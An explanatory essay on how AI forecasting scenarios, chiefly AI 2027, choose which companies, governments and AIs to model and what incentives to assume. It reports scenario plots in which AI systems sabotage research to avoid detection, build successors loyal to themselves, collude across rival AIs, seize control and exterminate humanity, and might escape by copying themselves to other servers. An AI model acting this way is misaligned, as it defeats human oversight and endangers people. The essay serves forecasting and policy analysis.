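# Choosing which actors to model in AI forecasting scenarios, and what to assume about their incentives

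## What a scenario forecast is and what it means to model an actor

A scenario forecast is a dated, concrete story of how advanced AI might develop. It is meant to be plausible, and specific enough that readers can later check it against events. Forecasters more often give a probability, such as a 40% chance that by 2030 some AI system will match the best human experts at every intellectual task, a milestone many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The most widely discussed scenario forecast is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival up to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, and beyond. Writing it meant deciding which organisations would appear, which would be ahead, and what each would want.

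### Why a story needs a cast

A probability forecast doesn't have to model actors. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group's scenario work, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software, and the median is the date by which he gives it a 50% chance of existing. His estimate doesn't depend on which company builds it. He revises the date when the evidence changes, and over many such forecasts anyone can check whether the events he rated at 40% happened about 40% of the time.

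Scenario planning developed separately from probabilistic forecasting. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes scenario planners as believing there are too many possible futures to assign probabilities to them, so one can only judge whether a future is plausible. *AI 2027* combines the two approaches by telling a story with numerical forecasts alongside it.

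Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth working out even when each is improbable. He gave the exact goals that the story's AIs end up with a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

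*AI 2027* was written by asking "what would happen next", period by period, until the story reached an ending. That draft was then thrown away and the process started again. Kokotajlo had used a similar method in August 2021 for *What 2026 looks like*, writing a history of 2022, taking it as given, writing 2023, and so on. This method requires choices about actors. If somebody steals an AI model one month, the next month's events depend on who did it. In *AI 2027* China steals one and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks. Russia tries too and fails, and the secrets its spies do collect are of little use because it has no serious AI project of its own. An author who writes only that "the labs race each other" is still modeling actors, and is assuming that every lab behaves alike.

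### The plot of *AI 2027*

The story opens in mid-2025, with AI agents that bungle everyday errands but already write useful code. The American company OpenBrain bets on AIs that speed up AI research, and by early 2026 its model Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. China's leadership responds by pooling the country's researchers and chips around its leading company, DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. OpenBrain's next system automates coding in March, and by September its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. The safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging research that might expose it, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the White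 House sets up a joint committee of officials and executives to oversee the company. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

From here the AI Futures Project wrote two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which wins over the company, the government and the military. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a sham treaty, and in 2030 the joint successor they build under it wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, two committee members switch sides, and the vote is 6–4 against carrying on. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds less capable models whose reasoning humans can read. It loses its lead, then regains it after the President closes the AI projects of its five nearest American rivals and sells it most of their computing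 power. A treaty with China follows in July 2028, and a small committee of Americans ends up in control of an AI that does what they intend.

### Four choices about actors

Many organisations appear in this story without affecting the plot. European leaders, for example, hold summits and demand a pause, to no effect. A modelled actor is one whose decisions the authors describe, which requires them to settle what it could do, what it knows and what it wants. It may be a company, a government, a person or an AI system, so OpenBrain and Agent-4 are both modelled actors. Modelling an actor involves four separate choices that are easy to confuse.

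The first is who is in the story. The AI Futures Project identifies most of the actors when it says OpenBrain is trying to win "the twin arms races", one against China and the other against its American competitors. The scenario names one American company, OpenBrain, and one Chinese company, DeepCent, and leaves the other American companies unnamed. OpenBrain and DeepCent are composite actors, invented organisations that each stand for several real ones, which let the project avoid singling out any company.

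Choosing the cast doesn't determine who leads, since the same cast could have had another company in front. In this story the leader is OpenBrain: "OpenBrain is building the biggest datacenters the world has ever seen."

The scenario also specifies the size of the lead, meaning how far the front company is ahead of its nearest rival: "We imagine the others to be 3–9 months behind OpenBrain." DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind by August 2027, after the theft. In the race ending the gap widens to three months, while in the slowdown ending it has closed by December 2027. A month of lead also represents more progress as AI speeds up research. OpenBrain's AIs multiply its rate of algorithmic progress by 10 in June 2027 and by 25 in August. DeepCent reaches 10 in August, two months after OpenBrain. Because OpenBrain moved at 10 to 25 times the old pace during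 those two months, the gap equals 20 to 50 months of unaided human research.

The last part of modeling an actor is the incentive assumption, which states what the actor wants and what it stands to gain or lose by each choice. *AI 2027*, for example, assumes that "OpenBrain wants to maintain a good relationship with the executive branch" because only the executive branch could still stop the company. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the company could be rewarded with less red tape, help with security, federal action to override state laws, and perhaps measures that slow competitors down. Much of the plot follows from this assumption, including OpenBrain's decision to show Agent-2 to officials.

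Changing one of the four need not change the rest. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later story on the AI Futures Project's blog, keeps OpenBrain in front but gives it two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind. This changes the cast and the size of the lead but not the leader. Actor substitution instead puts a different organisation in the same role to see which events still follow.

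### Incentives, payoffs and equilibrium in small numbers

Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing AI at the same pace. Each can either slow down for a few months to do safety work or keep racing. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one actor, counting everything, including profit, influence, safety and reputation. The table below uses invented numbers and lists A's payoff first.

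| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Whatever B does, A is one point better off racing, and that difference is A's incentive to race. The same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because neither company could do better by changing only its own action.

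Suppose instead that the leaders of each company believe a rushed system could harm them as much as anyone, so that racing alone is worth 2 to them rather than 4. If B slows, A now prefers to slow, because slowing is worth 3 and racing is worth 2. If B races, A still prefers to race. There are now two equilibria, one where both companies slow and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

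A lead can change the outcome even if the actors' preferences stay the same. If A is a year ahead in the original table, it can pause for a few months and stay in first place, so its payoff from slowing while B races rises from 1 to 3. A's best reply to a racing B is now to slow, while B, still behind, gains by racing whatever A does. The only equilibrium is for A to slow and B to race. A scenario author could therefore justify having A pause for safety work without assuming that its managers are unusually conscientious.

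The committee in *AI 2027* faces this kind of decision, and the argument it hears for continuing is that DeepCent is two months behind, so slowing down would give away America's lead. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's prose, argues more generally in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that whoever gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it at once, and whoever is about to come second has a strong incentive to do something drastic beforehand. If the two countries swapped positions, their incentives would swap too, even if neither government's values changed.

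### The most likely path and the median path

The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers into thinking its authors expected AGI by the end of that year. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode), but their medians were later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI in April 2025 was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

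For example, suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the other 42% spread thinly over the decades after. The most likely single year is 2027, but the cumulative probability is only 30% by the end of 2027 and 46% by the end of 2028, and it passes 50% during 2029. Forecasts of AI dates tend to have this long right tail because progress could be much slower than expected, but AGI cannot arrive before today.

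Several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, compared the old mode with newer medians and overstated how much the forecasters had changed their minds. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 by January 2026, and the group has since shortened its forecasts again. The scenario uses 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when drafting began in early 2024. Lifland told Filan that by the time Kokotajlo's median had moved later, shifting the story by a year would have been a great deal of work. A story's dates depend on one another, so they are harder to revise than a single forecast.

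"Most likely" is harder to define for a whole path. Lifland's example is a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. An author who always writes the most likely next event will never include it, because in each month it probably won't happen. But the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three (1 minus 0.97 to the 36th power). Lifland called this approach "degenerate" and thought the team should perhaps have included more surprises. The team tried to get the large matters (the date, the misalignment, the government's involvement) as close to right as possible, then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely.

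A median path is no easier to construct. The group reports that setting every quantity in a forecasting model to its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of many simulated runs with the quantities drawn at random. The size of a company's lead has a median, but some parts of a story, such as which company leads, do not. If five companies have chances of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of being in front, the best single pick has a 70% chance of being wrong. A composite company such as OpenBrain avoids that choice, but the story still assumes that one company is clearly ahead. The alternative is to write several stories, as in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of five that differ partly in whether a single actor dominates.

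### Descriptive and prescriptive scenarios

A descriptive scenario sets out what its authors expect, and a prescriptive one sets out what they recommend. *AI 2027* is descriptive, and Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they hope it does not come true. The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is prescriptive. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is the authors' guess at the most likely way for humans to stay in control from a bad starting position, but they do not endorse many of the choices in it. They had tried to write a safer version, in which solving the alignment problem took longer than two or three months, but could not find one that seemed realistic. Testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it works is now called scenario scrutiny. In this case the difficulty was with the actors, as Lifland said that the authors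 could hardly make the geopolitical assumptions that a long slowdown would need.

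## Which companies and governments published scenarios model, and why

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build advanced AI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba build it in China. A story that gave each company its own plans, secrets and setbacks would be hard to write and even harder to read, so scenario writers merge some companies, keep others in the background and drop the rest. They do the same with governments. Their choices depend a good deal on the scenario's purpose.

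### How *AI 2027* merges the companies

The AI Futures Project uses OpenBrain to represent the leading American AI labs, as a columnist noted in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Similarly, using DeepCent lets the project avoid singling out one Chinese company. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, to have strong AGI projects.

DeepCent, one of the two composites, becomes a real merger as the story goes on, with China's companies sharing first ideas and then model weights. The other, OpenBrain, stays a single company with American competitors, and its size is the scenario's assumption. By August 2027 it has 20% of the world's AI computing power, against 10% for China. The White House has a contingency plan to seize datacenters from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50%.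 All American companies together have 70%, so the trailing ones hold about 50% between them, two and a half times OpenBrain's share. If they pooled their chips and research, they would have a bigger project than OpenBrain's, but they never try this in the story. Only governments pool companies, Beijing from 2026 and the American president in the slowdown ending.

The trailing companies' one notable scene comes in July 2027, when they release AIs nearly as good as OpenBrain's were in January, realize they are losing, and lobby for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. They fail because the President already backs OpenBrain. A losing company does have reason to want such regulation, but it might also merge, poach the leader's staff or specialize in something else.

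AI 2027 doesn't derive its premise that American rivals are 3–9 months behind, but it does explain that a lead could last because the company with the best AI for AI research also improves its AI fastest. Kokotajlo and Lifland base their reasoning about the Chinese lag on DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, which was about as good. They think the true gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for a long time and had something comparable to R1 a few months before the launch. In the scenario, China is also short of chips. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its domestic chips are about three years behind the best.

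The argument about R1 applies to American rivals too. A company can keep its best model to itself for months, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, so outsiders can't easily tell from release dates whether a company that looks level with its rivals is ahead.

Among governments, *AI 2027* follows the White House and the Chinese leadership. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that Congress and the courts don't stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the government, before deploying them. But it defines deployment as release outside the company, so in May 2027 British officials still don't know what it is using internally. In August the White House gives Britain and other close intelligence partners limited access to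 Agent-3 because it wants its allies' goodwill in case of a conflict.

This cast made some readings of the story easier than others. In a LessWrong post responding to *AI 2027*, SE Gyges argues that people mostly took the scenario as a warning about competition with China, when its subject was unsafe AI. The post's example is an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance mentioned having read the scenario. Asked whether the United States could pause, given the arms race, if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. One interview can't show how readers in general took the story, but the only named competitor in *AI 2027* is Chinese, so it's unsurprising that a politician would remember that one. Another complaint is that OpenBrain is simply OpenAI under a thin disguise. Anyone who reads it that way will see a prediction that OpenAI wins, which *AI 2027* does not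 make.

### The 2021 cast

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* uses real company names rather than a composite leader. In its version of 2022, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have huge models of about the same size. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank that drew on it for its own scenarios, notes that the piece follows a single timeline through growth in computing power, algorithmic breakthroughs and institutional incentives.

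The AI Futures Project lists what Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions got right: AIs that reason step by step in writing, more computing power spent on each answer, $100 million training runs, and sweeping American controls on chip exports. The first three are good evidence that Kokotajlo can foresee technical trends, and the last is some evidence that he can foresee what a government will do. Nothing on the list concerns which company would be ahead, so it is little evidence of whether he or anyone else can predict the leader.

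### The objection to a composite leader

Critics of OpenBrain say that the real companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, differ in ways that matter and are closely matched. Much of the plot is about the race, and a race between near-equals is different from one in which everyone else is at least three months behind. The critics also doubt that a lead would last, because ideas spread. Researchers change employers and people talk at parties, which non-disclosure agreements only partly prevent. Companies also publish results, and spies steal secrets. OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it.

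*AI 2027* predicts that the gaps will widen, since better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The disagreement is therefore about whether this compounding widens the gaps faster than leaks close them. To use invented numbers, suppose the leader makes 1.5 months of ordinary progress each month while its rival makes 1. Without leaks, the gap grows by half a month every month. If leaks close a tenth of the gap each month, it stops growing at five months, when a tenth of it equals half a month. If they close a quarter, it stops at two months. Later, when the leader makes 10 months of progress a month and the rival makes 5, the same 10% leak lets the gap grow to 50 months of ordinary progress. The critics could therefore be right about 2026 and wrong about 2027, unless ideas also start to spread faster.

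The story includes these leaks. In May 2027 OpenBrain's employees still go to parties and live with housemates from other AI companies. The government then requires security clearances, and by August it is wiretapping the staff. These measures are meant to stop Chinese spies, but they would also keep secrets from American competitors, so a government worried about China may end up protecting the domestic leader's position. The critics' case would be stronger if the government did none of this.

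The scenario's team accepts part of the objection. It doesn't merge the companies in its wargames, the role-playing exercises that informed the story. It also agrees that the race has looked closer than it did when the scenario was written, and counts this against the composite. But it still considers a single leader a reasonable guess, since OpenAI's stumble may be the only reason the race is close. If one company is usually ahead, the race should return to that pattern, and in a few years somebody will probably lead by a couple of months.

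This last step relies on regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That works only if the normal state is known, which is hard to establish for advanced AI because its history is short and the number of competitors has changed. If each company's position is an independent draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of four months, the expected distance between first and second is about 4.5 months with two companies and about 2.7 months with five, because a larger field is more likely to contain a close second. An average from the years when few companies were competing would therefore overstate the lead to expect now. A couple of months is also less than the three to nine that *AI 2027* assumes, so the reply supports having a leader better than it supports the size of the lead.

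### Several companies and several AIs

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the version of the story with two close American rivals, also has more AIs whose goals matter. OpenBrain has Agent-4, DeepCent has Deep-2, Elaris Labs has Elara-3, and NeuroMorph has the Neuro series. They are not equally trustworthy. In the previous generation, Agent-3 and Neuro-2 are about equally misaligned, while Elara-2 is much better aligned.

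If a scenario has three American AIs, the government can compare them and switch, but if it has only one, the government must either keep it or shut it down. In the discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, readers describe the White House ordering Agent-4 shut down and American leaders relying on Elara-3 instead. A company and its AI are separate actors in this scenario, and an AI's closest ally may be a foreign competitor's AI. Agent-4 and Deep-2 end up on the same side, although one is American and the other Chinese. The AIs reach a deal, which another AI called Consensus-1 enforces, and one reader sums up the result as humanity keeping Earth while Agent-4 and Deep-2 take the stars.

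The more actors a scenario has, the more its author has to justify. One commenter points out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 must show Elara-3 how much power they have to bargain with it, but must also hide the weapons that give them this power. The commenter also asks why other countries would sign a treaty in which the United States gives up its advantage for no visible reason. Two companies, two AIs and two governments make 15 pairs of actors, and an author has to know roughly what the actors in each pair think of each other. Four companies, four AIs and two governments make 45. This is a practical reason to use composites, even for an author who agrees with the critics about the real industry.

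### Scenario sets that vary the field

CFG wrote the five scenarios in *The future of AI* for policymakers, with particular attention to Europe. They differ in how many developers compete and in whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or progresses more gradually. Each scenario has two endings.

Some fictional companies appear in more than one scenario. In the "Plateau" scenario, AI runs into technical limits. FrontierAI, the company most people consider the best, makes one last enormous training run, which succeeds in one ending. Rivals hire away its researchers and learn how it was done, and OmniAI, the leading American open-weight company, catches up within four months. In "Big AI", three American companies are tied, two more are close behind, and Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027. Investors press OmniAI to stop giving away its best models, and it does.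 In one ending, the European company NimbusAI becomes competitive, while in the other, Europe depends on American companies that threaten to leave.

CFG's assumptions about technology also change what the actors want. In one ending of "Big AI", the big companies care more about keeping users and selling products than about raw capability, whereas OpenBrain in *AI 2027* holds back its best model to speed up its own research. Beijing spends heavily in both scenarios, but in "Big AI" it stops short of an all-out arms race because AI isn't militarily decisive, while in *AI 2027* it nationalizes AI research. Neither scenario needs to assume that Chinese leaders are more or less aggressive than in the other, because they are responding to different technology.

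CFG's method for building its scenarios shows how an author can exclude an actor unintentionally. CFG started with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which either happens or doesn't, giving 2^9 = 512 combinations. It then removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest and developed the most useful. One factor is a "clear front-runner", a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. Another is a narrow American lead, in which the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. CFG ruled out having both without an international safety agreement, which removed 64 combinations.

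If the front-runner is American, the rule follows logically, because a company a year ahead of everyone is a year ahead of China. (In explaining the rule, CFG describes the narrow lead as at least a year, which reverses its own definition and removes the contradiction.) But if the front-runner is Chinese, the best American developer is behind, and therefore less than a year ahead, so both conditions hold. Taken literally, the rule excludes every future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead and no safety agreement exists. CFG might have good reasons to think such a future unlikely, but it isn't inconsistent.

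CFG's one-year threshold hides differences between shorter leads. OpenBrain doesn't count as a clear front-runner when it is 3–9 months ahead, or in Veld's story, where it is one month ahead. Yet the two plots diverge because of this difference. Yes-or-no factors make it possible to sort hundreds of futures, but a policymaker who wants to know how long a leading company could pause without losing its lead would need the number of months.

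The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has a different purpose again. In GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), officials offer departments five futures in which to test their policies. They built them from six critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both important and hard to predict:

- AI's capability
- how widely companies and countries share in frontier development, and who can use the models
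- security, including whether AI stays controllable
- adoption
- the loss of jobs
- global cooperation

Most of what other scenarios include in their cast of actors falls under the second of these. GO-Science asks how concentrated development will be and how long an advantage will last, and rates each scenario on a five-point scale. It expects frontier development to stay highly concentrated up to 2030, with the United States and China leading separate spheres of influence.

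GO-Science deliberately assumes no UK policy response, so that officials can ask what would happen if they tried one. If a scenario already included a successful British policy, a department could not use it to find out whether the policy was needed. This assumption would be a flaw in a forecast, since Britain will presumably do something, but it is right for a test as long as nobody mistakes the result for a prediction. GO-Science doesn't estimate how likely any of its scenarios is.

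Five scenarios can't cover every combination of assumptions, and the missing ones matter too. In "Open Frontier", AI progress slows and development is widely distributed. In "Take-Off", the only scenario where AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, development is concentrated and companies neglect safety as they race. No scenario has a take-off in which many developers share the frontier, so a department that tested its plans against all five would learn little about that case.

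The table compares the casts. "Background" means that an actor appears or is mentioned, but the authors give it little to decide.

| Scenario | Main actors | Left out or in the background | Lead | Reason for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | Real companies, including OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind | A single front-runner | Companies roughly level in 2022 | Models of similar size |
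| *AI 2027* | OpenBrain, DeepCent, their AIs, the White House, China's leaders | Other US companies, Congress, the courts, Europe | 3–9 months over US rivals; about 6 months over DeepCent, later 2 | Better AI speeds up research; China lacks chips, then steals a model |
| Veld's story | Three US companies, DeepCent, the AIs of all four, the White House | Most other countries | 1 month over each of two US rivals | A premise of the story |
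| CFG's five scenarios | FrontierAI, OmniAI, NimbusAI, the US, China, European institutions | A Chinese developer a year ahead without a safety agreement | Varies, from level to dominant | Varied deliberately, to cover different futures |
| GO-Science's five scenarios | Frontier companies and countries, mostly as groups | Any UK policy response | No figure in months; a five-point scale for distribution | Treated as a critical uncertainty |

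Every row depends on a judgment about which differences matter. The American lead over China gets the most explanation. The lead of one American company over another gets the least, although the critics of OpenBrain think it is more doubtful. Evidence about chips and model releases could support the claim of an American lead over China, but the claim that one American company leads another depends more on what happens inside private companies.

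### What a review of the field leaves out

RAND, an American policy research organization, reviewed AGI forecasting in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The review mainly covers when AGI will arrive, how fast AI will improve afterward and how quickly it will change the economy. It excludes comparisons of countries' AI capabilities and national strategies. Its research agenda consists of independent checks of forecasting models, forecasts of nearer milestones, better tests of AI's abilities, models of how AI spreads through the economy, and monitoring for early signs of rapid progress. None of these five areas is about which company or country will lead, or what the leaders will want.

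That is a large omission for scenario writers, and it makes some of the review's recommendations hard to carry out. Sarma and colleagues want forecasts that help people make decisions, for instance by estimating how AI timelines would change under a different diplomatic strategy. Such an estimate requires assumptions about how other governments and companies would react. They also propose that "red teams", groups whose job is to find flaws, construct scenarios in which a forecast's predictions fail. A red team could do this by changing which actor leads or by how much, but the review suggests looking at assumptions about computing power and algorithms.

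The review is more useful on how to infer what companies want. Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure, which might show that they expect transformative AI soon. Sarma and colleagues point out that a company might spend as much without expecting this, because letting a competitor get there first would be too damaging. The motive matters in a slowdown scenario because companies with the same spending might respond differently to a proposed deal. A company that spends out of fear of its rivals might gladly stop if they stopped too, while one that expects enormous gains from AI might use the pause to pull ahead.

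People can also agree on the forecast and still act differently. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. So when a company in a scenario "realizes AGI is near", the writer still has to specify the company's values, options and tolerance for risk to explain what it does next.

The review also mentions work by other RAND researchers, Matt Chessen and Swaptik Chowdhury, that classifies possible AGI futures by how centralized ownership is, how much control governments have and how fast AI improves. The first two criteria concern actors, so they could support a more systematic comparison of the actors in different scenarios. Sarma and colleagues use the classification only briefly and group the experts they discuss by their views on technology and the economy. They describe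 *AI 2027* as the most detailed statement of the view that more computing power will soon be enough for AGI.

Sarma and colleagues note in their RAND review that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. Scenario authors also read and advise one another. CFG drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 story and exchanged ideas with the *AI 2027* team, and Kokotajlo gave RAND feedback on its review. AI models trained on much of the same literature wrote most of the review's first draft, which people then checked and revised. If several of these projects put an American company in front, they may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached that view separately.

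## What changes when OpenBrain is replaced by another organisation

Nobody can say with much confidence which American company will be ahead when AI starts to automate AI research, so it matters how much of *AI 2027* would change with a different leader. One way to find out is to list OpenBrain's decisions and the motive assumed for each, then ask whether another organisation in the same position would decide the same way.

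### OpenBrain's decisions and the incentives behind them

OpenBrain's first important decision, in late 2025, is to prioritise AIs that speed up AI research over AIs that would make good products. Its assumed incentive is to stay ahead. The more of its own research the company automates, the faster it can go, and it prefers a bigger lead next year to more revenue this year. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* similarly predicts that leading companies will shift their chips from serving customers towards producing training data and automating research.

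Money still matters to OpenBrain. In 2026 it takes in $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing alone, so it needs investors who believe its lead will pay off. It also keeps selling its models, and mostly releases new ones when rivals get close. It releases Agent-1 after several competitors match its previous model, the cheaper Agent-1-mini when others seem to be catching up again, and Agent-3-mini in July 2027, after the trailing companies release AIs of their own.

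In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress, and decides not to release it. The safety team has found that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to copy itself to other servers and survive there. That is a respectable reason to keep the model in-house, but the AI Futures Project puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision and adds that the company really wants to focus on its own research. Chips that answer customers' questions can't run experiments at the same time, so a release would take computing power away from that research. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that further training is still improving the model a great deal, so there is no particular reason to stop and ship it. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that AI companies in general probably won't release many new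 models during an intelligence explosion, when AIs rapidly improve AI.

OpenBrain doesn't tell the public what Agent-2 can do, though a company could disclose a model's capabilities without releasing it. Kokotajlo and Lifland say AI safety researchers had for years considered automated AI research the most important dangerous capability, mainly because a company could use it internally and move too fast for anyone to keep up. OpenBrain cites this danger as a reason not to inform the public. When Agent-2 arrives, 200 employees, only 10 of whom work on alignment, know its full capabilities, as do 50 government officials and a number of Chinese spies. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't give a motive for the secrecy, but the obvious one is to avoid interference from voters, legislators and competitors.

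OpenBrain's preference for speed does the most damage to its security. About 5% of its staff work on security, and in early 2026 the company mostly blocks them from adopting policies that could slow research. Its security is then at the second of RAND's five levels, which is enough to stop only low-priority attacks from capable hacking groups. It reaches the third level, which covers insiders and top criminal gangs, before China steals Agent-2, but resisting a determined government takes the fourth or fifth. This part of the story has some support from real companies. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that security experts at major AI labs tell him China has probably penetrated the labs already, and that the measures that might work would slow the labs down against competitors.

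The theft of Agent-2 depends heavily on this choice. To protect Agent-3, OpenBrain closes many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its datacenters, which slows progress relatively little and means that a similar theft would take more than three months. Part of that time is due to Agent-3's larger file, about 10 terabytes against about 3 for Agent-2. But the same restriction would still have stretched the theft of Agent-2 from under two hours to about a month, long enough for somebody to notice and stop it. A company that cared a little more about security might have closed those connections a few months earlier, and DeepCent would have had to train its own model.

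OpenBrain's wish to stay on good terms with the executive branch also shapes what happens next. Officials who see Agent-2 are most interested in its hacking ability. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, but the tech industry leaders who advise the President talk him out of it, and he settles for stricter security terms in a defense contract. In August the President asks whether the AIs are really on America's side, and OpenBrain assures him they are fully obedient. In these exchanges the company wants protection and the officials want a weapon. Kokotajlo has described the government in the story as incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists, and has said a competent one would act differently.

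The last step is the choice between racing and pausing. In September 2027 the safety team asks OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. When the question reaches the joint committee in October, the chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and monitoring while research continues at almost full speed. In the race ending, the company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem.

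Fear of DeepCent would influence any company in this position, but the high standard of proof is more specific to OpenBrain. In the slowdown ending, researchers find enough evidence against Agent-4, and Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that this means enough for OpenBrain's leadership. Most people would have accepted far less. Agent-3, which is supposed to help align Agent-4, has also learned from its training to share the company's optimism and its contempt for "doomerism".

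Both of the story's endings start from a company that puts enough effort into catching a scheming AI to suspect one, but not enough to confirm it. OpenBrain's level of effort is Kokotajlo and Lifland's best guess for the leading company, but they say the real level could easily be significantly higher or lower. If it were much lower, nobody would notice that Agent-4 was sabotaging research, so there would be no memo, no leak to the *New York Times* and no committee vote. If it were much higher, the safety team might have had firm evidence by September and a much easier argument to win.

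### Four organisations in OpenBrain's place

The substitutions below change only the leading organisation. The date, the technology, the 3–9 month lead, DeepCent and the White House stay as they are in *AI 2027*. The verdicts come from argument, not experiment, and "survives" means that the event would probably still happen.

| Event in *AI 2027* | Large firm with other revenue | Company founded on safety commitments | State project | Open-weight developer |
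|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts AI research ahead of products | Partly: its other businesses need chips | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Keeps its best model in-house | Survives | Survives, for a different reason | Survives | Fails |
| Hides dangerous capabilities | Survives | In doubt | Survives | Fails |
| Loses Agent-2 to Chinese spies | In doubt | In doubt | Less likely | No theft needed |
| Courts the White House | Survives | Survives | Fails: the government runs it | Survives |
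| Sells Agent-3-mini to the public | In doubt | In doubt | Fails | Gives it away, if allowed |
| Keeps using Agent-4 | Survives, less firmly | In doubt | Survives | Can't decide for others |

A large firm with other revenue, such as Google, doesn't need investors to keep believing in its AI, but its AI lab has to compete with the rest of the firm for chips. According to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, a large portion of Google's computing power isn't available to its AI lab, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or uses it elsewhere. Epoch AI's best guess in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* is that DeepMind uses slightly under half.

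That fraction is large enough to change the course of the scenario. In August 2027 DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half the computing power. If the leader were a firm that owned as much computing power as OpenBrain but gave its lab only half, the lab would have no more than DeepCent and would lose most of its speed advantage. The firm could move chips to the lab, but only by taking them from profitable businesses and paying customers. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, including Google, so a firm like this also earns money from rival labs.

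Large firms may also be slower to benefit from the AIs they build. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a LessWrong post, argues that relationships and procedures usually hold back software organisations more than their tools do. The post says that making algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 would require OpenBrain's employees to have adapted to AI agents better than anyone else in the industry, while also hiring quickly. Adapting that well is plausible for a young company that reorganises around its models, but less so for one with a hundred thousand employees.

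A large firm would have somewhat less reason than OpenBrain to continue when the final vote came. OpenBrain spends more than it earns and has made large promises to its investors, so losing the race might ruin it. A firm with a profitable search engine would still be rich if it came second, so its payoff for slowing down while a rival races, in the table in the first section, would be higher. It would still share the committee with government officials who were afraid of China, though, so the result might not change.

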